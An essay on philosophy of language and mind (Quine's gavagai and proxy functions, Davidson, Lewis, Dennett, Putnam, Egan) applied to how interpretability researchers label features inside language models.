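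The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a linguist who points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker agrees, "gavagai" seems to apply to whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist has assumed that an expression in the question means "is the same as". If it instead means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker who uses "gavagai" for rabbit parts would also agree.

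Quine calls these assumptions analytical hypotheses. They pair pieces of the foreign language with pieces of English, and a linguist can usually keep one by changing others. Two linguists could therefore write translation manuals that contradict each other but both fit everything the speakers say or would say in any situation. Most linguists would choose "rabbit", on the principle that short words tend to stand for conspicuous whole objects. Quine accepts this principle as a working rule but denies that it is a discovery about the speakers.

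### Proxy functions

The gavagai example leaves some doubt about whether a linguist could make all the adjustments. Quine's later argument from proxy functions removes the doubt, at least for simple languages. A proxy function assigns each object to another object, or to itself, so that no two objects are assigned to the same one. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, uses a function f that assigns London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon, the Moon to London, and everything else to itself.

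Now keep every word of English and change only what the words stand for. Each name refers to the partner of the object it used to refer to, and each predicate is true of the partners of the objects it used to be true of. Suppose that, of the three objects, only London is foggy:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Everest |
| "Everest" | Everest | the Moon |
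| "the Moon" | the Moon | London |
| "is foggy" | true of London | true of Everest |
| "is a mountain" | true of Everest | true of the Moon |
| "orbits the Earth" | true of the Moon | true of London |

"London is foggy" was true because London was foggy. It is still true, because "London" now refers to Everest and "is foggy" now means something like "is the partner of a foggy thing", which is true of Everest even if there is no fog there. "The Moon is foggy" was false and is still false, because "the Moon" now refers to London, which is not the partner of anything foggy.

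The general argument is short. Let a name refer to x, and let a predicate be true of the things in a set S. The new interpretation replaces x with f(x), and S with f(S), the set of partners of the things in S. Because f never gives two objects the same partner,

x is in S if and only if f(x) is in f(S)

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Predicates such as "is larger than" work the same way, with f applied to both objects in each pair. "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they join, and "something" and "everything" cause no problem because every object is also some object's partner.

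Reynolds objects that, by Quine's own standards, equal truth values are not enough for a good translation. If a speaker came to believe that Everest did not exist, she might still accept "London is foggy" but reject the claim that London's partner is the partner of a foggy thing. The same evidence would then lead her to accept one sentence and reject the other, so one would be a poor translation of the other. This is a good objection to the argument about translation, but it does not affect the proof about truth values.

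*Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005) separates two premises in the argument. The first is that people's use of language, described as behavior, is compatible with many different assignments of reference. The second is that only use, described this way, determines reference. Proxy functions support only the first premise. Anyone who holds a causal theory of content will reject the second, since Everest had no part in how people came to use the word "London".

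The causal reply is much weaker against the gavagai example. Robert Williams (2007) points out in *Gavagai again* that words with causal links to rabbits typically have similar links to rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts. The gavagai alternatives therefore fit the causal links, but there is no general proof that they preserve every sentence's truth value, and Williams doubts that one is possible. A naturalistic theory of content can therefore rule out Everest quite easily but still have trouble ruling out rabbit stages.

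### Single words and whole sentences

Quine distinguished inscrutability of reference, which concerns what individual terms refer to, from indeterminacy of translation, which in the stricter sense he came to prefer concerns what whole sentences mean. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), he complained that readers had put too much weight on the gavagai example, which illustrates only inscrutability. As a complete sentence, "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part", so any of the three can translate it.

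Quine gave an example from Japanese, which uses an extra word called a classifier when counting things. In the phrase for "five oxen", the classifier might combine with the number to make a form of "five" used for animals, while the noun means "ox". Or the noun might mean "cattle", and the classifier might work like "head of" in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase means "five oxen" either way. *Quine's indeterminacies* reports that Quine held there is "no question of right and wrong" between these accounts.

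With indeterminacy of translation, rival translations can give a whole sentence different meanings. Quine argues for it from physics. Suppose theories A and B contradict each other about things nobody can observe, but agree about every possible observation. A linguist who accepts A is translating the work of a foreign physicist. By matching sentences about observations, the linguist learns that the physicist's theory fits the same observations as A. But B fits them too, so the linguist may be able to interpret the physicist as believing either one. Asking more questions won't help, because the linguist can translate the answers either way.

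Quine takes a small mathematical example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers as sets in more than one way. John von Neumann identified each number with the set of all smaller numbers, while Ernst Zermelo identified each number after zero with the set containing only the number before it. The sentence "3 is a member of 5" is true on von Neumann's definition but false on Zermelo's, where the only member of 5 is 4, though both definitions give the same ordinary arithmetic. Harman recognized that the example is limited, because the sentence is nonsense outside set theory.

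The more of a theory observation leaves open, the further this second kind of indeterminacy extends. Quine thought it reached ordinary talk about ordinary objects, but he said that someone who thinks observation leaves theory open only in advanced physics need accept indeterminacy only there. If the argument carries over to AI, it probably applies less to a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" than to a label for something abstract, because passages and pictures connect the first more closely to observable things.

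### Opening the box

Quine's linguist can only watch and listen, while interpretability researchers can record and change every number inside a model. Quine thought this kind of internal access would not remove the indeterminacy. He warned that it is misleading to think of the speaker as a black box, because the indeterminacy does not come from a hidden fact that brain science might uncover. He expected a physical difference behind every genuine difference between mental states, but not behind every distinction that people can put into words. The distinction between the foreign physicist "really" believing A and "really" believing B may have no physical difference behind it.

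In *Word and Object*, Quine anticipates the suggestion that a bilingual speaker's brain might contain the correct translation. He grants that a bilingual's way of pairing sentences is "somehow in his nerves". But another bilingual could use each language in exactly the same way and still pair the sentences incompatibly. Finding the neural basis of each pairing would explain why the two translate as they do, but would not show that either was right.

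The same point applies to an artificial network. Suppose researchers find a direction that is active whenever a rabbit is present and that makes the model write about rabbits. They still have to choose between the labels "rabbit" and "rabbit stage", because the direction also needs interpreting, and measuring it more precisely does not supply an interpretation. This is a strong argument against the view that the activity alone shows which label is correct.

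Quine's further claim, that behavior is all that matters to meaning, is harder to defend here. *Gavagai and TZQQA*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes his argument that behaviorism is not optional in linguistics, because each of us learns a language by observing other people's verbal behavior and having our own corrected. But how people learn something does not settle what they end up with. Two pupils whose teacher marks only their answers to sums may always agree but use different methods. Likewise, pre-training scores a language model only on its predictions, and two models could make the same predictions through different internal steps.

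Quine also had reason to ignore the brain, because he wanted to describe a shared public language and individual differences in wiring would get in the way. Interpretability researchers want to know about one particular system, so those differences are part of what they study. Examining the system's internals gives them evidence that Quine's linguist lacked, and this may well eliminate some interpretations. But it gives them no basis for choosing between two interpretations that also agree about every internal cause and effect, as "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" may do.

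### Chomsky's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the problem Quine raised is not specific to meaning. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection, the evidence in every science is compatible with more than one theory, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. On this view, a linguist choosing between translations is in the same position as a physicist choosing between theories. *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* (Peterson 1984) describes critics who accept Quine's thesis for this reason but consider it harmless.

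Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Once scientists adopt a theory of nature, the theory settles which particles exist and what properties they have, even though the evidence would have allowed another theory. In Quine's view, the theory still doesn't settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit stages, because both translations are compatible with everything in it. He was also a physicalist, in that he thought the physical facts must settle all other facts. If they don't settle the translation, there is no fact about which translation is correct.

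This answer identifies a real difference, but it depends on the claim that the physical facts leave translation open. A defender of causal or teleological theories can accept that physical facts settle everything and hold that they settle content too, through causes, functions and history. Quine excludes this by allowing only matches between observation sentences to count toward a translation. The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Robert Kirk's objection that this nearly assumes the conclusion. If those matches are the only facts about translation, and they don't pick out one manual, then translation is already indeterminate, and the comparison with physics adds nothing. Dolan (1967) makes the related criticism that all the relevant evidence might settle a theory that part of it leaves open.

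Chomsky's reply therefore rebuts any quick inference from "the evidence fits several labels" to "no label is correct". In the choice between the bridge and the topic of a passage, for example, most passages fit both labels, but an invoice that names the bridge once might separate them. Until someone has run such tests, this is ordinary underdetermination. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the gavagai example to ask whether an AI system means what people mean by the same words. One of its cases is a classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background of pictures. A picture of a wolf on grass would reveal this serious failure, so it is not indeterminacy in Quine's sense.

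### Changing the basis and changing the translation

The algebra of feature bases resembles the argument from proxy functions. A change of basis by an invertible matrix A turns the amounts z into A⁻¹z and leaves the state itself alone. Suppose the next step in the network computes a number from the state, and let r be the list of weights that gives this number when applied to the amounts z. If the researcher also changes the weights to rA, the output is

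(rA)(A⁻¹z) = rz

so nothing changes. This is why the two-number network gave the same output along the axes and along the diagonals.

| | First change | Matching change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy function | what each name refers to | what each predicate is true of | every truth value |
| Change of basis | the amount of each direction | the weights that read the amounts | every output |

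In both cases, two changes cancel, so the final result does not show that anything has changed. But a proxy function changes what the words represent while leaving the words as they are, whereas a change of basis replaces the units into which the researcher divides the state and by itself assigns no content to them. Choosing a basis is therefore a way of dividing up vehicles, in the terms used earlier, and not a numerical form of Quine's indeterminacy, which concerns how a translation assigns contents.

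Both descriptions of the two-number state are also true, just as a table can be both one meter and about 39 inches long, whereas rival translations in Quine's sense exclude each other. Two researchers using different bases disagree only if each also claims that the model itself uses their directions as its units. Whether it does might have a definite answer, and some mathematical results show that, under stated assumptions, only one set of directions will fit.

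The way a linguist divides speech into words is a closer parallel to the change of basis. Quine says that two grammars can divide sentences differently and still give the same translation of every sentence. He calls this point more superficial than his own and says that people confuse the two.

Researchers who label features therefore choose both units and names, and settling the units does not settle the names. Suppose everyone agrees that direction 31,164,353 is a genuine unit of Claude 3 Sonnet. It might still represent the bridge, a stage of the bridge or an undetached part of the bridge. A proxy function would even allow the Eiffel Tower, if the researcher changed the feature's accuracy conditions to match. The feature would then be accurate on exactly the same passages as before. A causal theory can rule out the Eiffel Tower, as it ruled out Everest, but it does not rule out stages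 of the bridge.

Features are in one way harder to interpret than people. Quine observes that English speakers normally interpret each other by taking each word to mean what it means when they use it themselves, though other interpretations would also fit. Researchers can interpret a language model's English output the same way. But a feature has no word attached to it, so they have to start from its activity and effects, much as Quine's linguist starts from the rabbit.

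### Evans's reply and how features combine

Quine allowed that how expressions combine can settle some translations. If adding a word to short sentences reverses whether speakers agree with them, the word means "not". A researcher could look for a negation feature in the same way, by checking whether a feature reverses the model's answers across many statements.

In 1975, the British philosopher Gareth Evans argued that combination also counts against the odd translations of "gavagai". Robert Williams sets out the problem for undetached rabbit parts. Suppose "rabbit" applies to rabbit parts, and consider what "white" must apply to in "white rabbit":

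- If "white" applies only to white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot counts as a white rabbit, because its foot is both white and a rabbit part.
- If "white" applies only to parts of white rabbits, the phrase "white rabbit" works but "white house" does not.
- If "white" applies to parts of any white thing, houses work, but the brown rabbit counts as white again, because its toes are parts of a white foot.

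In a simpler case from Fodor, an ear still attached to its rabbit is part of a rabbit and also part of an ear. If "rabbit" applies to parts of rabbits and "ear" to parts of ears, then the attached ear is both a rabbit and an ear, which no English speaker would accept.

Evans did not claim to have ruled out every possible repair, and Williams tries to construct one. He lets "white" apply to a rabbit part when the thing it belongs to has a white outer surface. Whether that thing is the rabbit or the ear depends on which one the speaker is talking about. This deals with the brown rabbit, but Williams concludes that Fodor's sentence is still a serious problem. He has more success with rabbit stages, showing how to interpret the past tense and the counting of rabbits in terms of them. Two stages count as one rabbit if they belong to the same continuing animal. He covers only a fragment of English,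 but finds nothing in it that rules out the stage interpretation.

Evans's argument is good because it uses facts about the language that the simple gavagai example leaves out. It makes one strange translation much less plausible, but at least one other can still be defended.

A version of Evans's test for features would have to examine how they work together, not just which ones are active, since "a brown rabbit with a white foot" and "a white rabbit with a brown foot" might activate the same ones. The researcher would need to find what connects each color with its object in the model, swap those connections, and then ask about the rabbit and the foot. If the colors in the model's answers also swapped, the model would be tracking the rabbit and the foot as separate things. "Rabbit part" would then be a poor label for the rabbit feature, unless someone could reinterpret the color features,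 and everything else that combines with them, to match.

The test could be more useful for distinguishing the bridge from the topic. A researcher could give the model the sentence "A short article describes the long Golden Gate Bridge" and find what connects "long" with the bridge feature. If changing that connection alters the model's answers about the length of the bridge but not about the length of the article, the feature contributes the bridge to what the model represents. If it alters the answers about the article instead, "topic of the passage" is the better label. The test would help most where the two labels predict different combinations. It could not rule out "bridge stages" if someone reinterpreted every other feature to fit that label.

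Evans thought that such reinterpretations were usually wrong because they needlessly complicated the account of a language. For Quine, simplicity gives a translator a practical reason to prefer one manual, but does not make that manual true. The same disagreement would arise if a researcher labeled a feature "bridge" because "bridge stage" needed too many adjustments elsewhere.

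## The view that content is what the best interpretation assigns

Donald Davidson and David Lewis took up Quine's problem in the 1970s and gave the standards of good interpretation a larger role than he had. On their view, called interpretationism, a subject believes, wants and means whatever the best overall interpretation assigns to them, and nothing else is needed to make the assignment correct.

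If this view is right, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is true of a feature when the best interpretation of the whole model gives the feature that content. There is then a fact about whether the label is true, but nobody could learn it by studying the feature alone. How far the view settles what a feature represents depends on what evidence the interpreter may use and what makes one interpretation better than another. Davidson and Lewis disagreed about both.

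### Davidson's interpreter

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson imagines an interpreter who knows nothing about a speaker's language or beliefs, but who can tell when the speaker holds a sentence true. Suppose Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near him. The interpreter guesses that "Es regnet", when Kurt says it, is true if and only if it is raining near him. With many such guesses and an account of how words combine, the interpreter can work out when any sentence of the language would be true.

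Which sentences people hold true depends both on what they believe and on what their words mean. In an example of Davidson's, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have misjudged where the mast stood, or may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. One remark cannot settle which, because an interpreter can always explain it by an unusual meaning instead of a mistaken belief.

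Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, on which the interpreter should read the speaker as consistent and mostly right, as far as the interpreter can judge. If your companion calls every ketch a yawl, even close up and in good light, it is more charitable to conclude that they use "yawl" for ketches than that they misidentify the boat every time. Davidson thought that if someone seemed wrong about nearly everything to do with boats, we would have no reason to think their beliefs were about boats at all.

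Charity applies to language models in the same way. When researchers turned up Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude said "I" was the bridge. An interpreter could make this true by taking the altered model's "I" to refer to the bridge. But that would make "I can help you with that" false, so it would do little to make more of the model's statements true overall.

Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter has only behavior as evidence. (Davidson did let a subject's history matter, as his Swampman story shows.) On this view, a feature is therefore not evidence about content. It might help a researcher predict what the model will say, but the interpretation has to fit what the model says and would say, regardless of what produces it. Steering experiments only add more behavior, and from an altered model.

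### Lewis and the facts about Karl

Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974, in a paper with the same title. He imagines that we want to know a man called Karl, starting from complete knowledge of him as a physical system, and Chalmers quotes his statement of the problem: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The rest consists of Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis proposed six constraints on a solution:

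- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants what someone with his evidence and upbringing ought to believe and want.
- **Rationalization:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** he normally tries to say what is true in his language.
- **Generativity:** fairly simple rules give the meanings of his sentences from the meanings of their parts.
- **Manifestation:** his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
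- **Triangle:** his beliefs and desires come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Under Lewis's principle of charity, the interpreter ascribes beliefs that are reasonable, even if they are false. In the earlier example, a model still names Warsaw as Poland's capital after the capital has moved to Kraków. Its training text strongly supported that answer, so Lewis's interpreter can ascribe a false belief to it. This seems a better rule for language models, whose evidence is often out of date or wrong.

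P also includes everything inside Karl's head, so Lewis can admit features as evidence. Suppose a model refuses a request. On one interpretation it believes the request is dangerous, and on another it believes it lacks the skill. If researchers remove a feature that is active on dangerous requests and the model then complies, Lewis can count this directly in favor of the first interpretation. Davidson's interpreter would have to keep asking the model questions, and might get misleading answers.

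Allowing internal features as evidence does not, however, settle how to weigh them. Lewis's six constraints connect attitudes with evidence, action and speech, but not with directions in a model's activation space. The refusal case relies on a further principle, that the states causing an action should match the reasons the interpretation gives for it. That principle is reasonable, but someone could accept all six constraints and reject it.

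There is also some dispute over whether belief depends on internal workings at all. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, whose application depends on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones, whose application largely does not, and counts belief and desire as shallow. If belief is shallow, we should ascribe much the same beliefs to two models that would behave alike in every situation, even if their features have nothing in common.

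### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also started from behavior. We take what he called the "intentional stance" when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered the objection that this makes beliefs a useful fiction by arguing that beliefs are as real as other patterns. For him, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. The decimal expansion of 3227/555, for instance, is 5.8144144144…, and anyone who notices the repeating 144 can give the millionth digit without writing out the others.

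The shorter description may contain errors, as long as it is still shorter than the data once the corrections are added. Two descriptions can therefore pick out different patterns in the same data. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. One interpreter says that it gives the true answer, and another says that it gives the answer most people would give. The two rules predict the same answer to 900 of the questions, and the model gives that answer each time. On the other 100, it gives the true answer to 50 and the popular answer to 50. Each rule therefore predicts 950 answers correctly.

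Listing all the answers takes 1,000 bits. Identifying one of the 1,000 questions takes about 10 bits, so each interpreter can list the 50 exceptions to their rule in about 500 bits. If each rule can be stated in much less than 500 bits, both descriptions are shorter than the list, and both patterns are real. Yet the interpreters disagree about what the model is doing, and each explains answers that the other treats as noise.

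Dennett accepted this consequence. He held that two systems of belief attribution could differ substantially, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact to determine which one described the subject's real beliefs. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperature in different numbers, but that comparison does not fit interpretations that make different predictions.

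Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how beliefs relate to the physical levels below them. Engel finds Davidson's notion more realistic but still not enough to satisfy a realist. The first complaint seems right in the case of the 1,000 questions. If researchers could show that the model always works out the true answer, then replaces it with the popular one on some topics, most people would take this as evidence about which interpretation was better. Dennett could say they had found a third pattern, but he would need to explain why it deserves more weight than the other two.

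### The exchange over real patterns in language models

Linguists and philosophers debated this question for language models in 2026. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that grammatical categories are real patterns. Language models reliably assign a higher probability to "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" than to the same sentence with "is", but the mechanism behind this is probably messy and may match the category "grammatical subject" only roughly. Futrell and Mahowald think this would be a mistaken reason to drop the category. They borrow Dennett's example of aliens who predict human movements from atomic physics without knowing that anyone wants coffee. The aliens' predictions are perfect, but their theory is enormously cumbersome and leaves out what the cases have in common.

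In *Keeping it real*, a commentary on the article, Millière (2026) replies that a great many statistical regularities count as real patterns, and that interpretability research can establish something more specific by identifying which algorithm a model uses. To test whether part of a model's activity encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, a researcher runs the model on a sentence about a key and on a matching sentence about keys, then copies that part of the activity from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should switch from "is" to "are", and do so across many sentences.

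Millière recognizes that any network implements any algorithm if the mapping between them is complicated enough. He therefore accepts only reasonably simple mappings, and requires the algorithm to predict what happens under new interventions and on unfamiliar inputs. This test is stricter than Dennett's and would eliminate many weak interpretations, but it relies on a standard of simplicity that interpreters have to choose.

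In another commentary, *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman (2026) ask whether the patterns are supposed to be in the language that speakers produce or in their minds. They also suggest that linguistics may end up like climate science, in which researchers keep several incompatible models because each tracks something different. This is a more practical version of Dennett's example of two interpreters.

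In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer that belief is a good comparison because it, too, need not match any one mechanism. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though most have never thought about it, so there is probably no particular state in the head for that belief. Futrell and Mahowald welcome the methods Millière describes but are more doubtful that the results will show cleanly which algorithms are the real ones, partly because an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

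If beliefs are patterns of this kind, it may be a mistake to look for a feature that corresponds to each one. A model could believe that Paris is in France without having a single direction that represents that belief, so failing to find such a direction would be weak evidence against the belief.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers is more hopeful about getting from internal states to beliefs. In addition to Davidson's and Lewis's projects, he describes computational interpretation, in which the interpreter works out a system's propositional attitudes from its algorithm and states. For a neural network, the starting facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a "real-life task" because nobody knows enough about Karl's brain, but researchers know nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network.

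An interpreter also needs some facts about the network's surroundings. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical makeup, XYZ. People there who say "water" refer to XYZ, even if their brains match ours. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter such facts or settling for contents that depend only on the system's internal states, such as "the clear liquid around here".

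Chalmers wants the project to produce a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then the judgment that a certain queen move will win, with a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.8, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers would therefore record only the judgments active at the time, or the most important attitudes.

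He thinks that to decide what goes into the log, interpreters need to consider both what information a state carries and how the system uses it. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as *addition* or *democracy*. Use works better for those but often leaves several interpretations open.

An experiment on the language model GPT-J shows the risk of relying on use alone. Meng and colleagues (2022) found a middle layer that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Ascribing the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome on the basis of the first two outputs would make the model look more consistent than it is.

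Chalmers also describes a method that gets closer to whole propositions. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to find names in a model's activity, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Combining the probes' outputs gives the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, whereas a list of active concepts would give only *Greg* and *Italy*. The method works for a few kinds of statement that researchers choose beforehand, and it is not obvious how to extend it to goals. Chalmers expects the whole project to take decades.

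### Quasi-belief

Many people deny that a language model can believe anything. To avoid that dispute, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes something if its behavior can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as showing that it believes it. Interpretationists would call this belief, but Chalmers is only defining a term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He answers the objection that models are too erratic to interpret by saying that a core of consistent behavior is enough to ascribe many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on some topics.

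Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Yet the difference between ELIZA and a language model does not feel like one of degree. He thinks philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has the belief or only the quasi-belief. Chalmers can accept this, since calling a state a quasi-belief only leaves open for now whether it is a belief, but ELIZA shows how little a system needs in order to have quasi-states.

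The term is useful for discussing what a model will do, but less useful for interpreting features, because its definition mentions only behavior. It also leaves the problem of rival interpretations unsolved. If two appropriate schemes interpret the same behavior differently, the definition seems either to imply that the model has both quasi-beliefs or to need a further rule for choosing between them.

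### Whether charity leaves too many interpretations

Action depends on belief and desire together, so an interpreter can often change one and adjust the other to match. Suppose a model attaches a safety warning to an answer. The warning is worth something if the request is dangerous and is a nuisance if it is harmless. Here are two interpretations:

| | Credence | Value of warning | Credence × value |
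|---|---|---|---|
| First: dangerous | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| First: harmless | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Second: dangerous | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Second: harmless | 0.8 | −0.625 | −0.5 |

On both, the expected value of the warning is 0.5, so a rational agent would give it. But on the first, the model thinks the request is as likely as not to be dangerous, and on the second, it thinks danger unlikely and cares about it more. The trick is general. Let p(s) be the credence in a situation s, and u(a, s) the value of doing a in that situation. For any positive numbers g(s),

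Σ p(s) u(a, s) = Σ [p(s) g(s)] [u(a, s) / g(s)]

where the sum runs over all the situations. As long as the new credences still add up to 1, every action keeps its expected value, so no choice the model makes will separate the two interpretations.

Lewis's principle of charity can help choose between the interpretations. If the wording of the request made danger about as likely as not, the model ought to have a credence near 0.5, so the first interpretation is better. A probe that tracked the model's uncertainty might also help, for anyone who accepts internal evidence.

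Putnam's model-theoretic argument, which he developed in the late 1970s, is harder to answer. By a theorem of logic, for any consistent set of sentences there is some collection of objects, and some way of assigning the words to them, that makes every sentence true. If the collection has as many members as there are things in the world, we can pair each member with a different thing, leaving nothing out, and reassign the words to match. The words then refer to things in the world, and every sentence is still true.

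Quine's proxy functions leave false sentences false, but Putnam's method, which needs only consistency, can make them true. Suppose a model outputs two false sentences, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". Both are true if "Sydney" refers to Canberra and "Canberra" to Sydney. The swap would make another of the model's sentences, "Sydney has a famous opera house", false, but the interpreter can let "has a famous opera house" apply to Canberra. Putnam's argument shows that such repairs can always make every sentence in a consistent set true.

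This is a serious problem for any principle of charity that requires only true beliefs, because the strange interpretation makes more beliefs true than the ordinary one does. A natural reply is that "Sydney" refers to the city that causes people to use the word. Putnam answered that this reply only adds another sentence to the set, and that an interpreter can give "causes" a new reference along with the other words.

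### Lewis on natural properties

In his 1974 paper, Lewis said that if anyone proved that his constraints allowed two perfect but different solutions, that would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. In the 1980s he added a constraint to answer Putnam, crediting the idea to Gary Merrill. Some properties mark real similarities between things, while others group things arbitrarily. Being green is more natural than being "grue", Nelson Goodman's term for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Lewis held that more natural properties are more eligible to be what our words and thoughts are about. The best interpretation has to balance eligibility against fit with the subject's words and actions, and Putnam's assignments score poorly on eligibility because they lump unrelated things together.

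Lewis also explained why Putnam's answer to the causal reply fails. An interpretation must in fact assign natural properties to our words. It is not enough for the sentence "our words refer to natural properties" to come out true under some interpretation of "natural". Lewis's point is a good one, and defenders of the causal reply can make the same point about causation.

Lewis also uses naturalness to fill a gap in charity. Green emeralds examined before the date are equally good examples of grue emeralds, so an interpreter needs a reason to say Karl concluded that all emeralds are green rather than that all are grue. Lewis's reason is that a charitable interpreter ascribes natural contents unless something counts against them.

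For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, eligibility rules out a content such as "the Golden Gate Bridge in texts written before 2040 and the Eiffel Tower in later ones". It gives less reason to reject "bridge stages", because Lewis held that ordinary objects are made up of stages and so could hardly have dismissed stages as unnatural.

In *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007), Robert Williams objects to the measure of naturalness in Lewis's reply. Lewis measured how natural a property is by how long a definition it needs in terms of perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge. Ordinary properties do badly by that measure, since a definition of "cat" in terms of particles would be immensely long. Williams points out that logicians can build an interpretation of a consistent theory out of whole numbers, using arithmetical definitions that may be much shorter. Eligibility could then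 favor an interpretation on which our talk of cats is about numbers. A better measure of naturalness might still work.

In his later work, Williams gives more weight to what it is reasonable for the subject to believe and do. As Chalmers notes, he also combines two theories, explaining the content of perception by biological function and the content of thought by interpretation. This rules out the interpretation in terms of numbers, because perception already connects the subject with cats. A model trained only on text has no such perception, so its inputs connect it first with words.

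### Natural by whose standard

Lewis meant naturalness to be objective. A property's place in physics does not depend on who is thinking about it. But researchers who label features have no way to measure a property's distance from fundamental physics, so in practice they choose what seems natural to them. This is fairly safe when interpreting another person, who is likely to find the same things similar, but less safe when interpreting a network, which may not.

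Resnik (2026), in *Are language models models?*, imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become excellent conversationalists. He sees no reason to expect their minds to work as ours do. Sharks and dolphins, for example, both hunt fish, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence, citing similarities between artificial networks and the human visual system, though they agree convergence has to be shown case by case.

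Two experiments they cite show how much the answer can vary. Consider the sentence "The dog can swim" and the question "Can the dog swim?" A learner might conclude that questions move the first "can" to the front, or that they move the "can" of the main clause. The main-clause rule turns "The dog that can bark can swim" into "Can the dog that can bark swim?", while the other rule gives "Can the dog that bark can swim?" McCoy and colleagues (2018) found that recurrent networks, an older design, learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training data with a different training objective, and their networks learned the main-clause rule, which is based on grammatical structure.

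An English speaker would find the main-clause rule more natural and might ascribe it to both sets of networks. New sentences would show that this is wrong for the first set. The classifier that applied "wolf" to snowy backgrounds is a similar case. A charitable interpreter who assumed it sorted pictures by animal would keep finding errors, whereas "snow" explains nearly everything it does.

These cases suggest using the network's own standard, the properties it tends to generalize by. Researchers can discover this standard by experiment, and it can differ between networks trained on the same data. It is better suited to interpreting networks than human intuition or distance from physics, and it often shows which of two labels is wrong. But researchers can use it to choose between two contents only if the difference would lead the network to treat some input differently. "Bridge" and "bridge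 stage" may never do so, and in that case a researcher who writes "bridge" is following a human preference.

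## The view that labels are the researcher's tool

A researcher may write "bridge" rather than "bridge stage" simply because people talk about bridges. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), the philosopher Frances Egan argues that scientists who study the mind always choose which contents to assign to internal states partly to suit what they want to explain. She thinks this doesn't weaken their theories, because the states are real and have the same effects whatever anyone calls them. On this view, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is part of the researcher's explanation, not part of the model.

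### A theory and its gloss

Egan starts with an adding machine. One mapping, which she calls the realization function, sorts the machine's physical states into vehicles. Another, the interpretation function, assigns a number to each vehicle. The machine adds if the vehicles for 2 and 3 cause the vehicle for 5, and so on for other numbers.

The realization function has to follow the machine's causal structure, but the interpretation function leaves more room for choice. An unmarked slide rule, for example, joins two lengths end to end. This movement adds if each length stands for its number of centimeters, but multiplies if each length stands for the number whose logarithm it is, because log 2 + log 3 = log 6.

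A more realistic case, which Egan discusses in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), comes from David Marr's theory of vision. An early stage of visual processing smooths the pattern of light on the retina and computes how its brightness changes. A simplified version, without the smoothing, takes a row of brightness values f and computes at each position i

f(i + 1) − 2f(i) + f(i − 1)

For the row 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, the four middle positions give 0, 4, −4, 0. The sign flips where the brightness jumps, which in an ordinary scene is often the edge of an object. But the six numbers could equally be the loudness of a sound at successive moments, and the flip would then mark when the sound gets louder. Egan points out that the same device could serve vision in one setting and hearing in another.

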